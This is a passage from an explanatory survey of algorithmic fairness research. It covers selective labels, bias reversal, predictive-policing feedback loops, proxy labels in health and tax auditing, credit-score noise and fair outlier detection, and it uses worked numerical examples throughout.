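The result also changes if the model cannot use group membership. In the example, where the files are identical, such a model would predict 67% for everyone, since 100 of the 150 people hired did well. When files give partial clues to group membership, Rambachan and Roth show that more prejudice can move the gap between the groups in either direction. The direction depends on whether the people affected by the higher bar have files that look more typical of their own group or of the other.

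Reversal also depends on the form of the prejudice. Suppose the interviewer ignores interviews with B and hires half of the group at random. B's recruits then succeed 60% of the time, the same as A's, and a model of success treats the groups equally. There is no reversal because the interviewer used no hidden information about B. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that prejudice based on stereotypes, or on noisier judgements about one group, may lead to different conclusions. They also show that reversal still occurs with some kinds of random error in the selector's judgement.

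Finally, the theorem assumes that outcomes are recorded correctly. If managers in the example recorded only half of B's successes, the model of success among hires would predict 40% for B instead of 80%, and would disadvantage B instead of favoring it.

### The stop-and-frisk simulation

To test whether these effects appear in real records, Rambachan and Roth used data from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police could stop, question and search people on the street. The data cover 2008 to 2013 and include more than 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. They kept only African American and non-Hispanic white pedestrians, and only stops that led to a search, since stops without a search have no result.

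They split the searches into two parts. They used one part to fit a model that predicted the chance of finding contraband from the person's race, age, sex and build, the time and place, and the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object". They then deleted searches from the other part if the person's predicted chance fell below a threshold. Setting a lower threshold for African Americans let them simulate the records of a more prejudiced police force. They always kept half of the searches, but varied the African American share of those kept from 80% to 95%.

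Then they trained new models without the officers' stated reasons, which stood in for information that officers see but the data don't include. As the simulated prejudice grew, a model trained on the results of the remaining searches placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population. Models that predicted the search itself, or that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more of them there. All three results matched the theorems.

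The simulation is more a demonstration than a test. The researchers produced the prejudice with the same threshold rule that the theorems assume, so the simulation can't show whether real officers behave that way. They also started from a set of searches that real officers' choices had already shaped. The simulation does add evidence that the effects are large enough to see in ordinary data with ordinary methods.

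### Which label do organisations use?

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes the two labels that inherit bias as common choices in software for screening job applicants. Predicting the recruiter's decision is attractive because a vendor can then train on every applicant instead of only the few who got an interview.

In medicine, some illnesses count as present only if a laboratory test confirms them, so untested patients appear healthy in the records. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, note that doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease. A model trained on such records may recommend fewer tests for women, which would leave even more of their illness unrecorded.

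Training only on tested patients avoids this problem but discards many records, and it can leave the model with little data on patients whom doctors rarely test. Chang and Wiens instead let the model estimate the missing diagnoses, then adjust the estimates using each patient's probability of being tested. They tried this on artificial data and on the records of 5,301 hospital patients, for whom they simulated different testing policies. It reduced the performance gap between groups without reducing overall accuracy. However, the method assumes that doctors see nothing relevant beyond the recorded features, which rules out the hidden information that causes bias reversal.

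### Do selectors really have hidden information?

Li and colleagues checked this assumption using 88,666 applications for consulting, finance and data jobs at one Fortune 500 company, dating from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants without meeting them. The researchers trained a model on the 2016–2017 interviews to predict which interviewees the company would eventually hire, which is the label that should reverse bias, and applied it to later applicants.

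Black and Hispanic applicants made up 13% of the pool and 9.4% of the people recruiters interviewed in the later period, but only 4.2% of the people the model chose. The share of women, however, rose from 34% to 41%.

The result is compatible with the theorem, because the recruiters do not seem to have used any hidden information. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. Applicants passed by strict recruiters were no more likely to get the job than those passed by lenient ones, as they should have been if strict recruiters were picking out the best people by signs missing from the data. Recruiters reading a standardised online form see little that is not also in the data, so the mechanism behind bias reversal was probably missing. Li and colleagues also cite research from Eastern Europe in which hiring managers paid less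 attention to résumés with Roma-sounding names. Such prejudice would leave selectors with less hidden information about the group they disfavour.

The recruiters were poor judges in general. Among interviewed applicants, the kind recruiters preferred were no more likely to be hired than the rest. The researchers estimate that 32% of the model's choices would have been hired, compared with 10% of the recruiters'. They had to estimate the model's figure from the results of similar applicants who were interviewed, which is reasonable only if recruiters had no information that was missing from the data. Being hired is also a questionable label, since it depends on managers' judgements, which may be biased too.

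### When inconsistency helps

A field experiment at another company gave a more hopeful result, even with a less promising label. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) studied a large firm hiring software engineers. The firm had trained a model on four years of applications to predict who would receive an offer, counting applicants it never interviewed as failures. According to the theorems, this label inherits bias.

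The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave around 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. The firm picked half of these 800 at random and interviewed all of them, while recruiters screened the other half as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment. Applicants whom only the model would have chosen passed their interviews 37% of the time, and they were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the model and the recruiters favoured. Once hired, they were also more productive, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations on measures such as lines of code. They tended to lack the usual advantages, such as a degree from an elite college, a referral or previous experience.

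Cowgill explains this by the recruiters' inconsistency. Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between one applicant from A, who has a 40% chance of passing the interview, and one from B, who has an 80% chance. The recruiter is prejudiced against B but also moody, and picks B in a share q of cases. If everyone who doesn't pass an interview counts as a failure, the recorded success rates are

B: q × 80%  A: (1 − q) × 40%

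and the model always chooses the group with the higher rate. If the recruiter picks B 40% of the time, the rates are 32% for B and 24% for A, so the model always picks B. If the recruiter picks B only 25% of the time, the rates are 20% and 30%, and the model never picks B. The turning point is at one third. Above it, the recruiter's lapses provide enough evidence of B's quality to outweigh the prejudice. Below it, the model is worse for B than the recruiter was, because it removes the inconsistency that gave B an occasional chance.

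This is consistent with the theorem about inheritance. Rambachan and Roth compare models trained on the records of more and less prejudiced selectors, and in this example too, training on a more prejudiced selector's records lowers B's score. Cowgill compares the model with the recruiter it replaces, and a model can inherit part of that recruiter's prejudice and still treat B better than the recruiter did.

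A model's weights don't reliably show which applicants it helps. A model that deducts points for inexperience can still benefit inexperienced applicants if recruiters had deducted more. Accuracy on past data can also be misleading. In Cowgill's theory, a model fits past decisions best when recruiters were consistent, which is also when it has the least chance of correcting their biases.

Two doubts remain about the experiment as evidence on discrimination. The 2020 draft lists women and racial minorities among those who gained but gives no figures for them, and its section on the role of noise is only a heading. The theory also treats everything that only the recruiter sees as random noise, whereas bias reversal requires some of it to be informative. The random assignment of recruiters in the study by Li and colleagues supports the noise theory for résumé screening, but it cannot show whether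 the theory holds for interviews or street searches, where the selector meets the person.

Models also compare favourably with people in other hiring experiments. *A Brave New World of Hiring* followed applicants into their later careers and found that an AI assessment predicted their success in finding work substantially better than recruiters did. This partly avoids selective labels, because an applicant's career continues whether or not a particular employer makes an offer. In recruitment experiments by Avery and co-authors, evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when they could see the applicants' AI scores. The researchers calculate that the AI tool would have had to be substantially biased against women to produce less gender diversity than hiring without it.

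### Judges and algorithms in New York

Bail decisions also allow a good comparison between people and models. A court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new offence only if a judge releases that person before trial. In New York City, cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more defendants than others. The outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges can therefore help researchers estimate what similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have done if released.

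*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) describes a model trained on the outcomes of released defendants in New York. In a simulation, the model could have reduced failures to appear in court, the study's main measure of crime, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. It did not reduce racial disparities by itself, since about 90% of the people it would have jailed were Black or Hispanic, compared with 89% under the judges. But when the researchers required equal release rates for all races, failures to appear still fell by 23%. The judges had made so many errors that the model could reduce both crime and racial disparities.

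In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimated how much of the gap in judges' release rates between white and Black defendants was due to discrimination. To compare defendants with the same risk of misconduct, they needed the average risk among all white and all Black defendants, including those in jail. They estimated these averages by extrapolating from real judges of differing leniency to a hypothetical judge who released everyone. They concluded that about two thirds of the gap came from unequal treatment of people with the same risk, and they found signs of both racial bias and judges' use of race as a clue to risk.

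Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, then applied the same approach to a model. The model recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with identical potential for misconduct, even though race was not one of its inputs. This difference accounted for 77% of the overall racial gap in its recommendations. A simpler model, resembling a risk score courts already use, discriminated about as much.

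These findings make bias reversal less reassuring. The New York judges seem to have been prejudiced, yet the model, which learned from outcomes, still disadvantaged Black defendants. The disadvantage might have been greater if the judges had been fair, as the theorem suggests, but the study does not test that. A later paper, *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025), traces the problem to the inputs, which can differ systematically between people who would behave in the same way. For example, a Black defendant who would never miss a hearing might have more past arrests than an equally reliable white defendant because police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily. Measuring and removing such differences eliminated the discrimination. The new models also predicted misconduct more accurately, because the method corrected for the missing outcomes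 of jailed defendants.

Few organisations assign cases at random, so an auditor usually can't repeat this exercise. Measuring accuracy only on people with known outcomes may be misleading, for instance if the people whom judges jailed would not have reoffended. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study what an auditor can establish without knowing how cases were selected. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by demographic parity. They show that the available data are sometimes enough to prove that a current rule is needlessly bad. In those cases, they can construct an alternative that makes fewer errors for both groups and is no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its real-world applications are still in preparation.

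### When a model chooses its own data

In all of these studies, a model learned from records that people had produced. Once a model is in use, its own decisions determine which outcomes enter the next set of records. The best-known example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur and police patrol accordingly. Some crimes are recorded only if an officer sees them, so an area without patrols appears to have none of these crimes. Treating unseen crimes as absent is like counting unhired applicants as failures, except that the process repeats as the new records guide later patrols.

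*To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug use took place, based on a national health survey. Drug use was spread widely across the city, but recorded drug crime was concentrated in poorer areas with mostly non-white residents. Lum and Isaac then ran a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial forecasting product, on the police records. It would have sent officers to the areas that already had the most records, and Black residents would have been subject to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, despite similar rates of drug use. When the simulation assumed that extra patrols would uncover 20% more crime in the targeted places, the algorithm predicted an increasingly high likelihood of crime there.

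*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) explains the loop with a mathematical model. Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but past policing has left 60 recorded crimes in one and 40 in the other. The police divide 100 patrols in proportion to the records, and each patrol has a one in ten chance of finding a crime. On average, the first area gains six records and the second gains four, so the totals become 66 and 44. The first area still has 60% of the records, so the new data appear to confirm the old forecast. If the police sent every patrol to the area with more records, they would learn nothing new about the other.

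The outcome is worse when crime rates really do differ. Suppose patrols in the first area are twice as likely to find a crime, and both areas start with 50 records. To match the crime rates, the first area should get two thirds of the patrols. But it gains records from both its higher crime rate and its extra patrols, and the effect of the extra patrols grows over time. By the time the second area has 500 records, the first has about 5,000 and receives 91% of the patrols. Its share continues to rise towards 100%.

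Ensign and colleagues propose giving each discovered crime less weight the more heavily police patrol the area. In the first example, six crimes from 60 patrols and four from 40 both come to one crime per ten patrols, which correctly shows that the areas have the same crime rate. They also found that adding crimes reported by residents weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it.

Defenders of predictive policing reply that real systems mostly forecast crimes that victims report, such as burglary, and not drug offences. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which officers followed either an algorithm's forecasts or those of human analysts. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found the predictive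 policing company PredPol. The trial is direct evidence that the algorithm did no worse than the analysts in this respect. However, the analysts may themselves have been biased, and a comparison of arrests on different days could easily miss a feedback loop that builds up over years.

Victims' reports also have a selection problem. In *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) ran a simulation based on surveys from Bogotá, where some districts report a much smaller share of their crime than others. The forecasts moved police from districts with high crime and little reporting to districts where residents reported more, so people in the first group would get too little protection rather than too much policing.

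Hiring models can get into a similar loop, since an employer learns only about the people it interviews. Li and colleagues tried to break it with a second model that deliberately explores. It gives each applicant a score of

predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

where the uncertainty is larger for people whose combination of characteristics is rare in the data. Of two applicants with the same predicted chance, the model prefers the one it knows less about, and it adds the result to its records.

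Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3% of this model's choices, compared with 4.2% for the model that did not explore. An estimated 27% of its choices would have ended in a hire, compared with 32% for the other model and 10% for the recruiters. It had no diversity target, and a version that was not given race, ethnicity or sex also chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. The test used past data, so the model could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had also interviewed. In live use it would learn faster, and the bonus for uncertainty would shrink as evidence accumulated. Li and colleagues note that any gain in diversity from the bonus would then last only if the newly chosen applicants proved as good as the rest.

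## What if the data record the wrong outcome, or too few people?

Insurance records show spending for every insured patient, so a model that predicts medical spending avoids the problem of selective labels that affects hiring and bail models. But spending is only a proxy for illness, and it can be a worse proxy for one group than for another. A racial gap can then appear even if no prejudiced person selected the patients in the data.

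### Spending as a measure of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, drawing on its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for consideration, and the hospital asked doctors to review those above the 55th.

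The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have almost equal spending. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The researchers then compared the same scores with patients' health, using diagnoses and laboratory results. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than White patients with the same score. An auditor who checked the scores only against spending would have missed these differences.

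The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, but transport, work or childcare may still make it harder for poorer patients to get care. Trust may matter too. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients, randomly assigned to doctors, accepted more preventive care from Black doctors.

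For example, if a health system spends $2,000 per chronic condition on White patients and $1,600 on Black patients, and the programme admits anyone whose predicted spending is at least $8,000, a White patient needs four conditions to qualify and a Black patient needs five. This difference would remain even if the spending forecasts were perfectly accurate.

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

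| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from spending to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The researchers also estimate that removing the bias would have a larger effect, raising the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions, so the three retrained models are a better guide to what a new label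 can achieve.

Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and training method the same but used a label that combined health with spending, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

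Predicting spending had some justification, because the programme aims partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had used spending to judge the accuracy of ten leading tools. But such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase some other costs, such as primary care. Counting chronic conditions is also imperfect, because the count includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients have less access to doctors, the count may understate their illness, and the real gap could be larger. Neither label measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

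### Choosing which tax errors to look for

Even a label that records its target correctly can shift a burden from one group to another. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers for the 2014 tax year. The IRS does not collect data on race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods.

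Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. In its main programme for auditing this group, the IRS looks for people who claim too much in refundable credits, which the government pays even to those who owe no tax. The IRS could instead look for the largest total amounts of unpaid tax, including tax on undeclared income.

The researchers compared these targets using audits of randomly selected returns, which avoid the problem of selective labels. They trained one model to predict overclaimed credits and another to predict total underpayment, then simulated using each to choose 1.45% of claimants for audit, the actual audit rate. They also simulated audits chosen by someone who knew the true amounts.

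| How the audits are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The choice of target reverses the racial gap because the two targets capture different errors. About 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependant, such as a child, compared with 16% of other claimants. The tax rules may contribute to this difference, because they prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support the child, and Black Americans have a lower marriage rate. The largest underpayments came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately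 not Black. Hidden income can lead to larger losses for the government than an overclaimed credit, because the loss from overclaiming cannot exceed the maximum credit.

Changing the target would raise the total cost of these audits almost tenfold at the current audit rate. Auditing a return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other returns from this group. The additional underpayment detected would exceed the additional cost, but with its present staff the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

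The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, so the researchers could not run its actual model with a different target. Their best evidence is that their own model of overclaimed credits, trained on largely the same information, produced a similar gap. Whether the IRS chose the wrong target is also partly a political question. An agency may reasonably want to stop improper payments, although Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize errors in credits over other errors.

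The target explains only part of the gap. Audits based on predicted overclaims fall more heavily on Black claimants than audits based on true overclaims do, so the model's errors also contribute to the gap. Missing records might be one reason. The IRS uses birth certificates to check claims for children, and the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers are much more likely to lack information about the father.

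### When an extra input makes a model worse

Sometimes no better label exists. A judge may want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the records show only whether the police made another arrest. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) showed in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when the label is biased, an extra input can make a model better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime. Using every available input can therefore make a model worse, contrary to the common view that extra inputs will either improve its predictions or have no effect.

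Two people may have the same arrest record even though only one lives in a heavily policed district. If offenders there are more likely to be caught, the person who lives there has probably committed fewer crimes than the other. If districts otherwise have little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future. Yet the heavier policing can still make them more likely to be arrested again.

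For example, suppose two districts each have 120 residents, of whom 60 offend every year and 60 never do. Police arrest three quarters of the offenders in the first district and one third in the second. After a year, 75 people in the first district have no arrest, including 15 offenders. In the second district, 100 people have no arrest, including 40 offenders.

| People with no arrest so far | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
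|---|---|---|
| Will offend next year | 15/75 = 20% | 40/100 = 40% |
| Will be arrested next year | 20% × 3/4 = 15% | 40% × 1/3 = 13% |

A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and district gives the people in the first column a higher risk score, although they are half as likely to offend. Without the district, it would give both groups the same score, which is still wrong but does not rank them in the wrong order.

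Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded label, X the inputs already in the model and Z the input under consideration. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out reduces the mean squared error in predicting Y whenever

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] have opposite signs.

Leaving Z out helps if, among people with the same values of X, a higher Z goes with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. It also helps if Z is related to the label but, given X, is unrelated to the true outcome. But if the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise, more information generally improves the predictions.

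The data show how Z relates to arrests but not to crime, so a developer can check only half of this condition. In the first case study, researchers used 25,918 felony cases from a large US county to train two models to predict rearrest. One used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since nobody knew who had reoffended, the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The smaller model predicted offending better if, among people of the same age and arrest record, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend. The larger model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. Which model is better therefore depends on a difference in offending that the study could not establish.

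The second case study had a direct measure of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy, to train two models to predict spending. One used all 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described patients' current health, leaving out past spending and demographic details. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of these patients and selected more Black patients.

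This option is useful for an organisation that can't replace a bad label, but someone has to judge which inputs bear directly on the outcome. The admissions rubric similarly limited the model to relevant qualifications. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample. A sample too small to train a model may still be large enough to show which inputs to leave out.

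### Thin credit files

A lender can record the right outcome and still have too little information about some applicants. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used anonymised credit reports for 50 million Americans to test VantageScore 3.0, a common credit score, on mortgage applicants. To include rejected applicants, they checked whether people fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans or credit cards, in the two years after applying.

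The score was less accurate for disadvantaged groups. Its AUC was 7% lower for racial and ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

People can be denied loans because their scores are less accurate, even if those scores are not too low on average. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and in each of two groups, half the applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 50% chance. Applicants in group A have long credit histories, so the lender can tell the two kinds apart and approves the half with a 90% chance. Group B's histories are too short for this, so everyone in B gets a score of 70% and is rejected. If the cut-off were 60%, the lender would approve everyone in B and still only half of A. A lack of information therefore hurts a group when the cut-off is above the group's average chance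 of repaying.

Real credit files fall between these extremes. Blattner and Nelson model a lender that knows how noisy its information is and makes allowance for it. In the simplest version, with one signal and normal distributions, the lender's best estimate of an applicant's risk is

estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × group average, where w = V(risk) / (V(risk) + V(noise))

and V means variance. They estimate that the noise in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. If risk has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise for other applicants has one of 0.5, then w is 0.8 for them and 0.45 for minority applicants. A lender would then give a minority applicant with an unusually good score credit for less than half of the difference from the average.

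Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving smaller groups more weight in training reduced the difference in accuracy much, which suggests that the main problem was not the use of a single scoring formula fitted mostly to other people. About half of the difference came from the content of the credit files, such as how few loans or years of history they covered and whether they contained past defaults. The rest was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Data on payday loans did not explain this remainder, and Blattner and Nelson suspect that some groups' defaults are inherently harder to predict, perhaps because their incomes are more exposed to recessions.

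In a simulation of the mortgage market, making credit scores equally precise for all groups reduced the gaps in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the increase in approvals for minority applicants came from people whose risk was low enough that lenders should have approved them in the first place. Without such a change, the problem can perpetuate itself, because people who can't get loans can't build a record of repaying them.

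Better information would not remove the whole gap. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census data and found that differences in credit scores by race and family background come mainly from missed payments in early adulthood. The paper's 2025 version reports that different tests for bias in the scores give opposite results. Among people with the same score, Black borrowers miss payments more often, which suggests that the scores overstate their creditworthiness. Among people who go on to repay, the scores appear to be biased against Black borrowers. Blattner and Nelson show in simulations that noise alone can produce the higher rate of missed payments at a given score if the groups' underlying risks differ. More precise scores would therefore help reliable borrowers in a disadvantaged group, but could also reveal that others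 in the group are riskier than their current scores indicate.

### Would more data help?

A common remedy for discrimination is to collect records on more people from the disadvantaged group, but adding more minority borrowers to the training data would not lengthen anyone's credit history. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments that tested how much adding such records matters compared with the quality of the labels.

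The researchers used seven datasets, covering subjects from income and credit to chest X-rays. They altered the training data but not the test data, and repeated each experiment ten times. They removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's records to create under-representation, and changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative to create label bias. They also measured proxy strength by how well the other inputs predicted group membership.

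The table shows the gap in equal opportunity, meaning the difference between the two groups' true positive rates, in percentage points.

| Data and groups | Unaltered | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed | AUC for predicting group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 93% |
| Income, by marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 99% |
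| Reoffending, by race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 69% |
| Local crime rates, by race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 98% |
| Employment, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 68% |
| Credit risk, by age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 79% |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 99.8% |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 89% |

Label bias mattered most. Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group never changed the gap by more than three points, and removing the whole group clearly widened it only for income by sex and for chest X-rays. In every row, changing a fifth of the positive labels produced a gap at least as large as removing the whole group did.

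Strong proxies made label bias more harmful. In the four rows where the inputs predicted group membership with an AUC above 90%, changing all the positive labels produced gaps of 48 to 67 points. With weak proxies, a model can't easily tell which group a person belongs to, so the false labels also lower its predictions for the advantaged group. The gap is smaller, but only because the model misses more qualified people in both groups. Removing the strongest proxies one by one reduced the effect of label bias on the gap.

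The same study tested whether including a group in the data helps that group when a fifth of its positive labels are wrong. In six of the eight comparisons, leaving the group out entirely produced a smaller gap than including it. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so this is weak evidence for excluding anyone. But it suggests that adding people without checking their labels may achieve little.

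The finding about under-representation also has limits. A model can predict accurately for a group without that group's records if the inputs predict the outcome in much the same way for everyone. It will do worse if the relationship differs between groups, as when heart attacks cause different symptoms in women. Eight comparisons are too few to show how common such cases are. The unaltered test data also contain any errors in the original labels.

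The researchers warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend reserving scarce, carefully labelled records from disadvantaged groups for testing models, where they are more useful than in training. They also advise developers to compare several possible labels, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Label bias is easy to miss when the training and test data come from the same records, as at St George's.

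For developers without clean test data, the researchers propose a "Data Bias Profile" with three measures: the difference in the groups' shares of the data, how much better a model separates positive from negative cases in one group than in the other, and how well the inputs predict group membership. The profile for income by marital status showed strong proxies for marital status and signs of label bias, and removing the strongest proxy greatly reduced the gap. The employment data showed little of either, and removing the strongest proxy had almost no effect. The profile does not yet include thresholds for how much bias is too much, and it may not be able to tell incorrect labels from a real difference between groups.

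## Why is discrimination hard to see in unsupervised methods?

A few carefully labelled records can show that spending is a poor measure of illness, or that arrests are a poor measure of crime. Organisations often use unsupervised methods because they have no labelled records. For example, a bank may hold millions of transactions but no list of the fraudulent ones.

Without labels, an auditor can't count errors. As with the loan table, the auditor can check demographic parity but not equal opportunity, equalized odds or equal precision. Even demographic parity may be impossible to check, because many organisations don't record group membership and would first have to search for the people affected.

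Some unsupervised methods don't produce decisions. Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis*, point out that a forecast of repayment leads directly to a loan, whereas unsupervised methods make no such predictions. They suggest that researchers neglected fairness in unsupervised methods partly because it wasn't obvious why it mattered. Three common methods show how fairness can matter: outlier detection, clustering and principal component analysis.

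### Confusing rare with suspect

Outlier detection looks for records that differ from most others. Insurers can use it to find suspicious claims, and social networks to find abusive accounts. Investigators then look into the people it flags. The basic problem, as Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2021) describe in *FAIROD*, is that the method finds people who are statistically rare and its users hope they are also risky, but members of a social minority are rare by definition.

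Suppose 950 people belong to a majority and 50 to a minority. Their scores on some measure of behaviour are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, but the average is 0 for the majority and 2 for the minority. A detector that flags everyone whose score is more than 2 away from zero will flag about 43 people in the majority (4.5%) and about 25 in the minority (50%). The minority makes up 5% of the population but 37% of the people flagged.

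The difference in flag rates doesn't show whether the detector is wrong. The table gives two possibilities that would produce the same flags. In one, 2% of each group are guilty and the score is unrelated to guilt. In the other, the detector has flagged every guilty person and nobody else.

| Majority and minority | Guilt unrelated to the score | Only the flagged people are guilty |
|---|---|---|
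| People flagged | 4.5% and 50% | 4.5% and 50% |
| Innocent people flagged | 4.5% and 50% | 0% and 0% |
| Guilty people flagged | 4.5% and 50% | 100% and 100% |
| Flags that are correct | 2% and 2% | 100% and 100% |

Investigating the people flagged would soon distinguish these two cases, but it could also give false reassurance. In the first case, investigators would find that 2% of the flags were correct in both groups, which satisfies equal precision. Yet innocent members of the minority were 11 times as likely to face an investigation as innocent members of the majority. Investigators can't discover this from the flagged cases alone, and nobody checks the people who were not flagged, which is the problem of selective labels again.

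Shekhar and colleagues explain that hiding the protected attribute does not solve the problem, because each proxy variable (a feature correlated with group membership) adds another way for the minority to stand out. If an organisation later trains a supervised model on the investigated cases, the original imbalance can start a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing.

### Two attempts at a fairer detector

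Flagging the same share of each group is the obvious remedy, but it can hide careless decisions about one of them. Suppose a tenth of each group are fraudsters, and a detector flags exactly the fraudsters in the majority but a random tenth of the minority. Both groups are flagged at the same rate, but about nine in ten of the flagged minority members are innocent.

Shekhar and colleagues therefore wanted a detector that also finds the riskiest people within each group. They could not measure this directly without labels, so they relied on the ranking from an ordinary detector. Their starting point was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Records that don't fit the common patterns come out badly, so the size of the error serves as the outlier score. Their version, FairOD, minimises

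α × reconstruction error + (1 − α) × parity penalty + γ × ranking penalty

where α and γ set the importance of each part. The parity penalty grows with the correlation between people's scores and their group. The ranking penalty grows when the order of people within a group departs from the order in the original detector. FairOD uses the protected attribute during training but not when it scores a new person. A simpler method would flag the top few percent of each group separately, but it would need to know each person's group at the time of the decision, which the researchers regard as disparate treatment.

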